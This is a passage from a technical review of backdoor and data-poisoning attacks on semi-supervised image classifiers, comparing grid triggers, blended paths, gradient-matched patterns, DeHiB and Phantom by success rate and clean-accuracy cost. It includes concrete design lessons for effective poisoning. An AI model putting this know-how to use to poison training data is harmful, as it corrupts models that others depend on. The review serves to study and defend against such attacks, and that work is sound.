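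The complete defence cut the average success rate of several attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%, but this is weak evidence for the effect of conflicting labels. The defence's other two parts had already cut success from about 90% to 1%, and the blending step was added mainly to recover lost accuracy.

### Why similar attacks failed elsewhere

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that small triggers and adversarial perturbations fail against semi-supervised learning, which seems to contradict Connor and Emanuele's results. After Shejwalkar and colleagues put a trigger made of four bright squares on unaltered images of the desired class, FixMatch gave the desired label to only about 10% of triggered test images. Connor and Emanuele got 73.7% with a trigger in the four corners. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested the label-consistent attack, which perturbs images of the desired class much as Connor and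 Emanuele do, and it succeeded 0.1% of the time.

The poisoning rate probably explains much of this. Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the training data in these tests. Their results agree with those of Connor and Emanuele, whose perturbation attack stopped working below three times that rate.

Another result is harder to reconcile. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the four-square trigger on 5% of the training data in ordinary supervised learning. With the same kind of strong alterations that FixMatch uses, the attack's success rate was zero, compared with 83.4% without them. Too little poison can't explain the failure, because 5% of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, half the number in a class. The trigger's design may matter, or the alterations may have differed in strength. Testing both triggers in the same program would settle the question.

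DeHiB, an earlier backdoor attack on semi-supervised learning, fails for a different reason. It takes images from several classes, not only the desired one, and relies on perturbations to make the model give them the desired label. Random shifts and crops destroy the effect of these perturbations, so a perturbed aeroplane meant to be labeled "horse" gets some other label. DeHiB's success rate against FixMatch was 0.9% when the attacker had no access to the victim's labeled data.

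By contrast, Connor and Emanuele start with images that already belong to the desired class and perturb them only to make that class less obvious. If a random shift cancels the perturbation, the image is still an ordinary bird photograph with a trigger, which is usable as a poisoned image. Blending should be even more robust, because flipping or shifting a blended image doesn't change the blend ratio.

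### A path from a clean image to its triggered copy

In *Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr adapted Carlini's path into an attack that keeps the picture fixed and varies the strength of the trigger along each path. This reverses Connor and Emanuele's successful design, which varies the picture and keeps the trigger at full strength.

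The attacker picks an unlabeled image s of the desired class, for example a horse, and makes a copy d = s + T, where T is a high-intensity grid trigger. The poisoned images are blends of the two:

p = β · s + (1 − β) · d

Shejwalkar and colleagues used ten values of β between 0 and 1 for each of ten source images of horses, making 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of CIFAR-10. They expected the model to label each horse correctly, spread that label through the blended images to the copy with the full trigger, and learn to associate the trigger with "horse". They report that the attack "does not achieve high ASRs" (attack success rates), but give no figures.

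They suspect that all the poisoned images got the desired label, but that many of those with "lower β values" didn't help to install the backdoor. This doesn't match their formula. Substituting s + T for d gives

p = β · s + (1 − β) · (s + T) = s + (1 − β) · T

A blend with β = 0.9 therefore has only a tenth of the trigger's strength, and a blend with β = 0.1 has nine tenths. The trigger is faint when β is high, so blends with low β should contribute most. The 2022 version by Shejwalkar and colleagues has the same formula and wording, so the mismatch didn't arise when they revised the paper. Most likely they meant β to be the weight of the triggered copy and reversed it in either the formula or the sentence.

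They probably meant that blends with a faint trigger are wasted, which leaves too few useful ones. We can check this against their main attack, in which a grid trigger with an intensity of only 20 out of 255 on 100 images reached a success rate of 88.1% against FixMatch on CIFAR-10. An intensity of 20 is therefore clearly enough. If the ten values of β are evenly spaced and include 0 and 1, we can count how many blends reach that intensity.

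| Intensity of the full trigger | Blends per source image with intensity of at least 20 | Useful images out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 50 |
| 100 | 8 | 80 |
| 200 | 9 | 90 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call the full trigger high-intensity but don't give a number. If it was at least three times as strong as the trigger in their main attack, 70 or more of the 100 images should have been useful. If it was twice as strong, 50 should have been. Even that might have been enough against some methods, since their main attack on UDA reached 81.5% with about 50 poisoned images (0.1% of the data) at the same intensity of 20. Faint triggers can explain a somewhat lower success rate, but probably not a general failure.

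Another of their results casts doubt on the idea that weakening the trigger makes the attack much less effective. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger of the same intensity, the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time against MixMatch and 84.3% against its successor, ReMixMatch. They attribute the lower rate to ReMixMatch's blending of training images, which makes the trigger fainter, but MixMatch blends them too. The comparison is imperfect, because MixMatch had 4,000 labels and ReMixMatch had 100.

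### Other possible reasons for the failure

The small number of source images may matter more than the faint triggers. The main attack put the trigger on 100 different photographs, so the trigger was the only thing they all shared. The path attack used ten photographs, each in ten versions. A network can easily memorise ten horses, and it then gives every version a probability p close to 1 for "horse", with or without the trigger. Because 1 − p is then close to zero, further training adds almost nothing to the trigger's effect.

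An experiment with duplicates is some evidence against this. Shejwalkar and colleagues inserted several copies of each poisoned image while keeping the total at 0.2% of the training data, so they used fewer different photographs. The attack's success rate rose slightly against FlexMatch on CIFAR-10, from 87.9% to 89.1%. Against UDA it rose from 81.5% to 84.3%, but the 81.5% comes from an attack that poisoned only 0.1% of the data, so the comparison may not be fair. They don't say how many copies they used, only that the benefit depends heavily on the number. For example, two copies each of 50 photographs might work well even if ten copies each of ten photographs worked badly.

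The path is also less useful here than in Carlini's attack, where it carries the label "bird" to a deer that the model would otherwise label correctly. In the adapted attack, both ends of the path show the same horse, so "horse" is already the right label for both. A path could still help if the strong grid made the horse unrecognisable to the model, but the main attack avoids that problem more simply by using a faint grid. In a closer adaptation of Carlini's attack, the path would run from a clean horse to a deer with a trigger, carrying the label "horse" to an image where only the trigger is associated with that label. With 50 blends per path, ten such deer would take 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, and the model might learn the ten deer instead of the trigger.

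Two variations on the original experiment would distinguish between the explanations. The first keeps the ten photographs but uses only values of β below 0.5, so that every poisoned image has a strong trigger. If faint triggers caused the failure, the attack's success rate should rise sharply. The second keeps the full range of β but blends 100 different photographs once each, which should work better if memorised photographs were the problem. Five runs of each variation would take about 280 hours on one graphics card, based on the 28 hours Shejwalkar and colleagues needed for a full FixMatch run on CIFAR-10.

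## Which other backdoors work when the attacker controls only unlabeled data?

Several backdoors work without blending. The most successful ones put a trigger on ordinary photographs of the desired class and rely on the model to label them correctly. Shejwalkar and colleagues used a faint grid as the trigger. Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, used a pattern computed separately for each image. DeHiB, an older attack, is meant to make the model give the desired label to photographs of other classes, but it mostly fails unless the attacker knows the victim's labeled images.

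The table compares these attacks with Connor and Emanuele's, using results for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The studies used different numbers of labels and amounts of poison, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

| Poisoned photographs | Trigger | Labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired class, unaltered | Small pattern in each corner | 250 | 73.7% |
| Desired class blended with others, α = 0.4 | Small pattern in each corner | 250 | Consistently high |
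| Desired class, unaltered | Faint grid over the whole image | 100 | 88.1% |
| Desired class, unaltered | Computed pattern, different for each image | 4,000 | 97.1% |
| Several classes, perturbed (DeHiB), labeled images known | Fixed pattern | 100 | 35.8% |
| Several classes, perturbed (DeHiB), labeled images unknown | Fixed pattern | 100 | 0.9% |

### What blending adds

Blending mainly makes up for a weak trigger. Connor and Emanuele's corner patterns already worked on clear photographs, and worked better on ambiguous ones. Feng and Li made a similar comparison using a single 8-by-8-pixel square. They added it to clear photographs of ships, then tried CLB, an attack that first makes the photographs harder to recognise by blending or perturbing them. On CIFAR-10, CLB did better against all six learning methods tested, raising the average success rate from 42% to 53%. The gain was 27 percentage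 points for Mean Teacher but only 1 for FixMatch.

On SVHN, the square had almost no effect on five of the six methods, with or without CLB. Ambiguity therefore seems to strengthen a trigger only if the model is already learning it.

A grid over the whole image needs no such help. In ordinary supervised learning without strong alterations, it reached 99.8% on clear photographs with 0.2% of the data poisoned. But every backdoor requires the attacker to add a trigger to the image at test time, whereas Carlini's path of blends can change the label of an unaltered photograph.

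### The dispute over DeHiB

*DeHiB* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first backdoors for semi-supervised learning. The attacker trains a model on the victim's labeled images, then perturbs photographs from several classes so that this model gives them the desired label. Finally, the attacker adds a fixed trigger to the photographs and uploads them as unlabeled data.

If the victim's model makes the same mistakes, these poisoned images are nearly ideal, because the model labels an aeroplane, a car and a bird all as "horse", and the trigger is the only visible feature they share. Yan and colleagues report that the attack works on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

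Shejwalkar and colleagues found much less success on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the training data poisoned, and almost none when the attacker didn't have the labeled images.

| Method | Labeled images known | Labeled images unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 22.0% | 1.0% |
| ReMixMatch | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| UDA | 21.2% | 1.2% |
| FixMatch | 35.8% | 0.9% |
| FlexMatch | 16.9% | 1.2% |

They blame the random shifts and crops made during training, which spoil the perturbations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training also shifts and crops the images when the attacker knows the labeled data.

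The attacker's substitute model may explain the rest. For the second column, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave the attacker a random sample of CIFAR-10 as large as the labeled set. The FixMatch sample had only 100 images, too few to train a good model. But the attack on MixMatch succeeded only 1% of the time even with 4,000 images. So a reasonable substitute isn't enough, and the perturbations probably depend on errors that a model learns from the victim's particular labeled images.

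The two groups' assumptions also differ in other ways. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the original attack poisoned 10% of the data, fifty times as much as in their table, but that it also fails at that rate without the labeled data. According to Feng and Li, DeHiB and its successor DeNeB assume that the victim trains a model on the labeled images alone before adding the unlabeled ones. An attacker with the same labeled images can copy that first model closely. FixMatch and its relatives use both kinds of data from the start, so there is no such model to copy. When Feng and Li tried DeNeB on models trained this way, its success rate was 8% to 9% for all three methods, about what random guessing would give.

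Both groups' results can therefore be right. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) states, as Shejwalkar and colleagues do, that access to the labeled data may be unrealistic. Such access is more plausible when the labeled images come from a public dataset.

### Three design lessons

Shejwalkar and colleagues drew three lessons from the attacks that failed:

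1. The poisoned photographs should come from the desired class.
2. The trigger should cover the whole image, so that cropping or blanking out a patch can't remove it.
3. The trigger should withstand noise and repeat itself, so that any part of it is enough.

The first lesson has the best support, because Feng and Li reached it separately. The success rate of their own attack on FixMatch fell from 97.1% to 8.8% when they took the poisoned photographs from several classes instead of one. Restricting DeNeB to the desired class raised its success rate, but only to between 19% and 30%. Carlini's path is an exception, since it gets the desired label for a photograph of another class by surrounding it with blends.

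An attacker can follow this lesson fairly easily by picking out pictures of horses by eye or, for large collections, with software. In a related attack on models that adapt to new unlabeled data, *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) lets the attacker choose images by the labels that CLIP predicts for them.

The second lesson seems to hold only when the attacker poisons few images. Connor and Emanuele's corner patterns leave most of the image untouched, yet they worked at higher poisoning rates. On SVHN with FixMatch, Feng and Li's single square succeeded 67% of the time with about 500 poisoned images, while the four squares that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested succeeded 3% of the time with about 150.

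The evidence for the third lesson is weaker. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried three other full-image patterns (a ramp, a wave and a set of circles), and all of them failed. In the 2022 version of their paper, they present this as proof that a trigger has to repeat, but in the 2023 version they concede that the ramp and the wave are "somewhat repetitive". So repetition alone is not enough, and something else about the grid must matter too, perhaps its sharp edges.

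### The grid trigger

The grid consists of evenly spaced bright pixels added to the photograph. The attacker sets their brightness, width and spacing. A blanked-out square 16 pixels wide could hide a small trigger completely, but it covers only a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image and leaves the rest of the grid in place.

Shejwalkar and colleagues added this grid to 0.2% of the training data, which is 100 images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about 150 on SVHN and 200 on STL-10. For UDA on CIFAR-10, they used only 50 images. The table shows median attack success rates over five runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and three on STL-10, and the rates from a single run on CIFAR-100.

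| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | Not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | Not tested |

The same grid never produced the desired label on models trained without poisoned data, so these rates are due to the backdoor rather than the grid itself confusing the model. The paper's text reports success rates above 80% "in all the cases", but four of the 18 results are between 49.8% and 57.1%. Even these lower rates would be serious for a victim, since the attacker could try a second photograph.

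The table doesn't show which methods are most vulnerable, because the experiments used different numbers of labels and grid intensities. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch had 4,000 labels and a grid intensity of 30 out of 255, while FixMatch had 100 labels and an intensity of 20. A fainter grid doesn't always mean a weaker attack, since FixMatch on CIFAR-100 learned the backdoor at an intensity of only 10.

Shejwalkar and colleagues don't explain all of the weak cases, but some may be related to low accuracy. On SVHN, the backdoor was weak only in ReMixMatch and FlexMatch, which also had the lowest accuracy without an attack (87.6% and 85.4%, compared with at least 94.4% for the other three methods). The pattern is less clear on STL-10, where MixMatch had the lowest accuracy but an attack success rate of 86.2%. MixMatch also had three times as many labels there as the other methods, and a brighter grid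 than UDA, FixMatch and FlexMatch.

### The label first, then the trigger

In the grid attack, the model first has to learn to label the poisoned horses correctly. It then learns to treat the grid as a sign of "horse", because the grid is the same in every poisoned image and easier to learn than the varied shapes and colours of real horses.

This order explains why the grid attack needs so little poison. The label the attacker wants is the correct one, so ordinary training helps the attack. In DeHiB, the attacker needs the model to misclassify an aeroplane, while all the clean aeroplane images in the training data teach it the correct label.

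Measurements during training fit this account. FixMatch gave the poisoned images the pseudo-label the attacker wanted before the attack began to succeed. Shejwalkar and colleagues saw the same order in ReMixMatch, which adjusts its predictions to keep any one class from dominating. The model's confidence that the poisoned images were horses started low and then rose sharply, and the attack's success rate rose after it.

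Stronger evidence comes from Narcissus, a backdoor made for supervised learning that adds a computed pattern to photographs of the attacker's desired class. With 0.2% poison, it succeeded 99.5% of the time in supervised learning on CIFAR-10 with strong alterations, but at most 1.3% of the time against FixMatch. The poisoned images came with the desired label in supervised learning, whereas FixMatch had to label them itself. In the examples shown, it labeled horses carrying the pattern as a deer, a cat and a bird.

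Shejwalkar and colleagues also attribute Narcissus's failure to the strong alterations, which they say cut up its pattern. This is unlikely, because in supervised learning those alterations hardly affected Narcissus, though they reduced the four-square trigger's success to zero. That result is another reason to doubt that a trigger has to repeat. Narcissus seems to fail mainly because its pattern keeps the model from recognising the horse.

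The order of events can also explain one of the weak cases, UDA on STL-10. UDA recognised only 77.5% of ordinary test images from the desired class, the lowest figure of the five methods, so many poisoned images probably never got the desired label. The order of events can't explain FlexMatch, which recognised 88.8% of those test images, slightly more than FixMatch did.

If the attack depends on correct labels, giving the victim more labeled images shouldn't prevent it. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of labeled images from 50 to 500 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with FixMatch, and the attack's success rate was almost always above 90%.

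### Patterns computed by matching gradients

Feng and Li's attack replaces the fixed grid with a pattern that a generator network computes for each image. The attack resembles the gradient matching described earlier for supervised learning, but it installs a backdoor instead of changing how the model classifies one photograph.

The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and then trains the generator with it. Suppose the desired class is "ship". Let x be any photograph, x_b the same photograph with the generated pattern, and x_s a photograph that the substitute confidently classifies as a ship. The generator learns to minimise

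‖∇ℓ(ship, x_s) − ∇ℓ(ship, x_b)‖² + λ‖x_b − x‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The first term makes training on a patterned image change the model as training on a real ship would, and the second term keeps the pattern faint. The attacker then adds patterns to photographs of ships and uploads them.

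With 500 poisoned images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at least 87.1% of the time against each of six learning methods, and 97.1% of the time against FixMatch, the most vulnerable. On SVHN, success ranged from 28.7% for Virtual Adversarial Training to 79.6% for FixMatch. Feng and Li allowed the pattern to change each pixel by up to 27 brightness levels. Lowering the limit to 7 reduced success against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 97.1% to 64.4%.

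The "zero-knowledge" attacker still needs data similar to the victim's. In the main experiments, the attacker trained the substitute model on the victim's own dataset. A more realistic test used CIFAR-100 with one class replaced by ships, and the attack still succeeded 94.3% of the time.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the poison. The substitute is already confident that x_s is a ship, so the gradient for x_s is close to zero. The easiest way to match that gradient is to find a pattern that makes the substitute confident that x_b is a ship too. Such a pattern is an ordinary adversarial example, and these often fool other models, even ones trained on clean data. The paper doesn't report how often its patterns fool a model trained without poison, though Shejwalkar and colleagues checked this for their grid.

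Feng and Li suggest that Virtual Adversarial Training resists the attack because it trains on adversarial perturbations, which their patterns resemble. The failed test with poisoned photographs from several classes is evidence against this, since the patterns alone had almost no effect. But the model in that test was also trained on patterned images with correct labels, which may have taught it to ignore the patterns.

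### Attacks since 2025

Most recent work on these backdoors seems to concern defences, but some of it also reports new attack results. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* retested the grid and also tested a trigger from research on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from images without labels. This trigger makes small, rapid changes in brightness across the image and is harder to see than the grid. Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the grid succeeded 93.8% of the time and the newer trigger 90.2%.

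This is only a partial replication of the grid attack. Five of the eight grid results for FixMatch and FlexMatch match those of Shejwalkar and colleagues to the decimal, and the paper says it reuses some of their numbers. The other three are new and all above 90%.

Against FlexMatch, the newer trigger reached 86.4% on SVHN and 75.8% on STL-10, where the grid reached only about 50%. However, the grid figures are among the reused ones, and FlexMatch also had higher clean accuracy in the new runs (94.9% on SVHN, compared with 83.9% in the old run). The better result may therefore come from the training and not from the trigger.

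Backdoors can also work when neither the attacker nor the victim uses labels. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) demonstrated this for self-supervised learning, and *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that sort images into groups. These models learn to give two altered copies of an image similar representations, and a trigger visible in both copies is easy to match. With 10% of the images poisoned, a model grouped 76.5% of clean STL-10 images correctly but only 10.4% of triggered ones. On ImageNet-10 the drop was smaller, from 88.4% to 73.3%. The attack needs far more poisoned images than the grid attack does, and the experiments measured how much it disrupted the grouping, not whether images landed in a group the attacker chose. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues also gave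 each class its own trigger, which requires knowing which images belong together.

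## What do these attacks cost in clean accuracy?

Backdoor attacks and attacks on single images usually lower clean accuracy so little that the loss is hard to tell from ordinary variation between training runs. The large losses come from Phantom, an attack designed to cause them. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points by poisoning 5% of the unlabeled images.

One might expect these attacks to lower clean accuracy, because the model trains on its own guesses. Training on a poisoned image with a wrong pseudo-label changes weights that the model also uses for clean images. More poisoned images, or stranger ones, should produce more wrong pseudo-labels and therefore more errors on clean images. Most attackers want to avoid this, because a victim who sees accuracy drop may inspect the data or discard the model.

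A small drop would be hard for the victim to notice, however. People use semi-supervised learning because they have few labels, and measuring accuracy takes labels too. If the victim sets aside 250 labeled images for testing and the model gets 90% of them right, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.9 · 0.1 / 250) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points. Researchers who test on the 10,000 labeled test images of CIFAR-10 have a standard error of only 0.3 points. They can also train an unpoisoned model for comparison, which a victim with a poisoned dataset can't do.

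### Attacks on single images

Carlini states that the poisoned models kept their normal accuracy in all his experiments, but he doesn't tabulate the figures. The claim is easy to believe. He took his target images from the test set, so on CIFAR-10 a successful attack that changes nothing else lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The blended images get wrong labels, but few real photographs look like a blend of a bird and a deer, so those labels should affect few other images.

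In a side experiment with Carlini's blends, Knauer and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned images, 100 times as many as his smallest attack uses. UDA's accuracy still rose from 79.6% to 81.0% with the spacing he recommends, and to between 82.5% and 86.0% with three other spacings. Knauer and colleagues suggest that the blends regularised the model, keeping it from fitting its few labels too closely.

The unpoisoned run may have been a poor one. When Knauer and colleagues replaced 10% of the images with plain black ones, accuracy rose even further, to 89.1%. With only 40 labels, results depend heavily on chance, including which images have labels. The experiment still suggests that thousands of blends needn't reduce a model's accuracy. It doesn't show that a hundred successful attacks would leave accuracy unchanged, because the number of successes is unknown.

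### Blends and perturbations with a trigger

Connor and Emanuele found that accuracy stayed at around 90% as they made the perturbations in their backdoor attack stronger, while the attack's success rate first rose and then collapsed.

For blended images, clean accuracy began to fall at a blend ratio of 0.6, the same ratio at which the attack stopped working. Connor and Emanuele show the size of the fall only in a graph.

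Their comparison of triggers gives exact figures, and again accuracy hardly depended on whether the attack worked.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in each corner | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| One 8-by-8-pixel patch | 94.5% | 89.4% |
| One 4-by-4-pixel patch | 1.4% | 89.9% |

They also varied the poisoning rate of the perturbation attack from 0.08% to 5% of the training data. Above 0.6%, success rose and then levelled off, and they don't mention any change in accuracy.

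Accuracy fell at a ratio of 0.6 but not at 0.4, possibly because a working backdoor protects the rest of the model. If the trigger predicts the labels of the poisoned images, the model can fit those labels without changing how it classifies ordinary images. Once the trigger no longer predicts a class, the model has to fit the labels using the distorted image content instead. But the strongest perturbations also defeated the backdoor, and accuracy stayed stable there, so this can't be the whole explanation.

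These results come from short training runs of 100,000 steps. A full FixMatch run takes about ten times as many and reaches 94.9% accuracy with the same 250 labels. A small drop in clean accuracy could appear, or disappear, with the additional training.

### The grid trigger

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy with and without their grid trigger in 18 combinations of dataset and method. Overall accuracy fell in 11 of them, rose in 3 and stayed the same in 4, with an average change of −0.2 points. Accuracy on clean images of the desired class rose in 9 combinations and fell in 9. The table shows the combinations with the three largest changes in each measure.

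| Dataset and method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the desired class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 91.1% → 93.5% | 97.5% → 97.6% | 88.1% |
| SVHN, FlexMatch | 85.4% → 83.9% | 96.3% → 96.6% | 50.1% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 94.4% → 93.2% | 95.4% → 95.8% | 83.7% |
| STL-10, FlexMatch | 88.1% → 87.8% | 88.8% → 85.8% | 49.8% |
| STL-10, UDA | 88.1% → 88.6% | 77.5% → 80.4% | 57.1% |
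| SVHN, FixMatch | 94.5% → 94.5% | 96.3% → 93.9% | 97.1% |

The changes in overall accuracy look like noise. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran three other backdoor attacks in the same 18 combinations, and all three mostly failed. Overall accuracy still changed by −1.4 to +3.5 points, compared with −1.5 to +2.4 for the grid. On SVHN with FlexMatch, accuracy seemed to fall by 1.5 points with the grid but rise by 0.7 to 3.5 points with the failed attacks.

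*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reports similar results for FixMatch models trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Across five attacks with success rates from 1.3% to 93.8%, the undefended models all had clean accuracy between 93.9% and 94.8%. There was no unpoisoned model for comparison, so these figures can't show how much poisoning lowers accuracy, but the most successful attacks didn't produce the least accurate models.

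The grid probably does affect accuracy on the desired class, but not always for the worse. It changed that accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.9 points, while the failed attacks changed it by between −1.7 and +1.4. The grid's range is wider even though it covers only 18 results, compared with 54 for the failed attacks.

A loss of this kind is easy to miss in the overall accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a 3-point fall in one class lowers the overall figure by only 0.3 points, the same as the change on STL-10 with FlexMatch. With a hundred classes, the drop would be 0.03 points. Testing each class separately would help a victim only if they had enough labeled test images. If the 250 test images from the earlier example include 25 of the desired class, the standard error for that class is about 6 points, which is larger than the 3-point fall.

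Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the 3-point fall to how FlexMatch selects training images. FlexMatch trains on fewer images of a class once the model is confident about it, and the grid makes the model more confident about the desired class. This is plausible, but with FlexMatch the desired class lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and gained 0.3 on SVHN.

They also suspect that the grid can raise accuracy by giving the model an extra clue to the desired class. That can't explain the largest rise, on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, where accuracy on the desired class rose by 0.1 points. This added 0.01 points to overall accuracy, and the other 2.4 points came from classes without the grid.

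A poisoned model can become more accurate on the desired class by predicting that class too often. If it labels too many images "horse", it will get more of the real horses right and more of the other images wrong. Consistent with this, accuracy on the desired class rose slightly on SVHN with MixMatch and FlexMatch, while overall accuracy fell. These changes are small enough to be chance, but counting how often each model predicted each class would show whether the poisoned models overpredict the desired one.

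### A small cost on SVHN

Feng, Li and colleagues also found almost no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their computed patterns. FixMatch had 93.6% accuracy without poison and 93.8% with it. Letting the pattern change each pixel by up to 54 brightness levels instead of 7 raised attack success from 64.4% to 98.6%, but accuracy stayed between 93.6% and 93.8%. Accuracy was 93.9% when they poisoned photographs from several classes and the backdoor failed.

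Their SVHN results do suggest that poisoning lowers clean accuracy. For each of six learning methods, they report accuracy without poison and with four different backdoors. The unpoisoned accuracy was the highest of the five for all six methods. If poison made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 15,625 (5⁶). The poisoned models were on average 0.4 points less accurate, and the largest loss was 1.1 points.

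The SVHN models lost accuracy even when the backdoor failed, as most did, so the loss didn't depend on a working backdoor. Among the models poisoned with Feng and colleagues' own patterns, the one trained with Virtual Adversarial Training lost the most accuracy, and the attack was also least successful against it. On CIFAR-10, the unpoisoned model was the most accurate for only two of the six methods, about what chance would give. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference between the datasets, because 500 images are a smaller share of SVHN than of CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues don't say how many runs each figure covers, and if the unpoisoned figures are the best of several runs, the apparent loss could disappear.

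### More poison can weaken a backdoor

The grid trigger worked best when about 0.2% to 0.4% of the training data was poisoned. Clean accuracy hardly changed in that range, so an attacker would limit the amount of poison to keep the backdoor effective, not to preserve accuracy.

The model doesn't learn the trigger if too few images carry it. When more images are poisoned, some of them get wrong labels, for reasons that remain unclear.

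The trigger may be responsible, because it can spread a wrong label as easily as the right one. If the model mistakes a few of the triggered horses for deer early in training, training on them links the grid to "deer". This raises the probability of "deer" for the other triggered horses. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the model trains on poisoned images two and a half times as often as at 0.2%, so the wrong link would grow more than twice as fast, perhaps before the model has learned to recognise horses. If so, the weaker runs should contain a partial backdoor for some other class. Counting the labels the model gives to triggered test images would reveal it.

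Other backdoors don't show the same decline. The success rate of Connor and Emanuele's perturbation attack levelled off at high poisoning rates, and Feng and colleagues' patterns succeeded 97.1% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. The decline could be specific to the grid, or to the shortened training runs in which Shejwalkar and colleagues observed it.

The mix of poisoned images can matter more than their number. Connor and Emanuele ran several attacks with "automobile" as the desired label, always using 500 images:

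- With unaltered automobiles plus a trigger, the backdoor was weak. Replacing 50 of them with blends at a ratio of 0.55 made it much stronger.
- With automobiles perturbed by up to 8 brightness levels, the backdoor already worked well. Replacing 25 of them with images perturbed by up to 32 levels helped slightly.
- Replacing 125 of them in the same way made the attack fail.

An attacker who makes the poison steadily stranger will therefore probably lose the backdoor before losing much clean accuracy.

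### Phantom, an attack on accuracy itself

Knauer and colleagues designed Phantom for an attacker who wants the model to be bad. This might be a competitor, or someone who demands a ransom for revealing which images on a platform are poisoned. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph r and blends it with a faint pattern p:

m = (1 − v) · r + v · p

The pattern consists of the middle parts of two labeled images from different classes, placed side by side. In the main tests the visibility v was 0.1, so a pixel with brightness 200 in the photograph and 40 in the pattern becomes 184. Such a faint copy is enough to give the photograph a wrong pseudo-label because all three learning methods classified their labeled images perfectly within four epochs, long before they could recognise much else.

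The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different shares of the unlabeled set. The attack on half of the set used a much more visible pattern, with v = 0.6.

| Unlabeled images poisoned | FixMatch | UDA | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 79.6% | 74.8% |
| 0.1% | 77.8% | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.5% | 79.4% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| 3% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 65.1% |
| 5% | 83.7% | 68.7% | 64.9% |
| 50%, more visible pattern | 36.1% | 46.9% | 23.8% |

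UDA and MixMatch mostly lost more accuracy as the amount of poison grew. FixMatch lost less at 5% poison than at 0.1%, but the difference may be due to chance. Its four results from 0.1% to 5% have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the same as the average standard deviation Knauer and colleagues found between repeated runs. FixMatch may have lost about 9 points regardless of the amount of poison in this range.

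Some of that loss may appear only because the unpoisoned run scored unusually high by chance. When Knauer and colleagues removed 10% of the unlabeled images and added no poison, FixMatch's accuracy fell to 84.6%, close to the 83.7% with 5% poison. The evidence that poison lowers accuracy is stronger for UDA and MixMatch, which reached 77.0% and 73.0% after the same removal, well above their accuracy with 5% poison.

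The same control changes how to interpret the last row. With half of its unlabeled images deleted, UDA had an accuracy of 50.9%, so poisoning that half did little more harm than deleting it. FixMatch and MixMatch had accuracies of 75.2% and 63.3% after the deletion, and each scored about 39 points lower when that half was poisoned instead. Poisoned MixMatch did worse than MixMatch trained without unlabeled data, which had an accuracy of 32.2%.

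Phantom also lowered accuracy on other datasets, with drops ranging from 5 points on STL-10 to 16 on SVHN for UDA with 5% poison. Knauer and colleagues uploaded poisoned images to private accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest and downloaded them again. The platforms' compression didn't remove the effect, and FixMatch trained on the downloaded images had between 63.3% and 76.4% accuracy.

Another experiment tested whether wrong labels cause the damage. The attacker prepared patterns using CIFAR-10's ten classes, but the victim sorted images into only three groups: machines, small animals and large animals. Accuracy didn't fall. Knauer and colleagues explain that a truck copied faintly onto an aeroplane no longer causes a wrong label, because both are machines. But if the attacker picks the other classes at random, only about 27% of the copied images belong to the same group as the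 photograph they are copied onto, so the rest should still cause wrong labels. Perhaps three broad groups are so easy to learn that the model recovers from the wrong labels.

### When a trade-off appears

Knauer and colleagues argue that a backdoored model can still have good clean accuracy, because the backdoor only adds a response to inputs that ordinary users never supply. Phantom's goal conflicts with what the model learns from the clean images, so a few poisoned images have to outweigh many clean ones.

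The results mostly support this argument, and they suggest more specifically that accuracy suffers when the model gives wrong labels to many images that look like ordinary ones. Phantom causes such errors on photographs of every class. The most successful backdoors use photographs of the desired class, whose labels are correct. Carlini's path causes wrong labels, but only for a few dozen images that resemble almost nothing in the test set.

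None of these studies found a backdoor or single-image attack that became more successful at the expense of overall accuracy. For blended images with a trigger, accuracy fell only when the attack failed. On SVHN, it fell slightly whether or not the backdoor worked. The closest result to a trade-off was on SVHN with FixMatch, where the grid succeeded 97.1% of the time and accuracy on the desired class fell 2.4 points, but overall accuracy didn't change.

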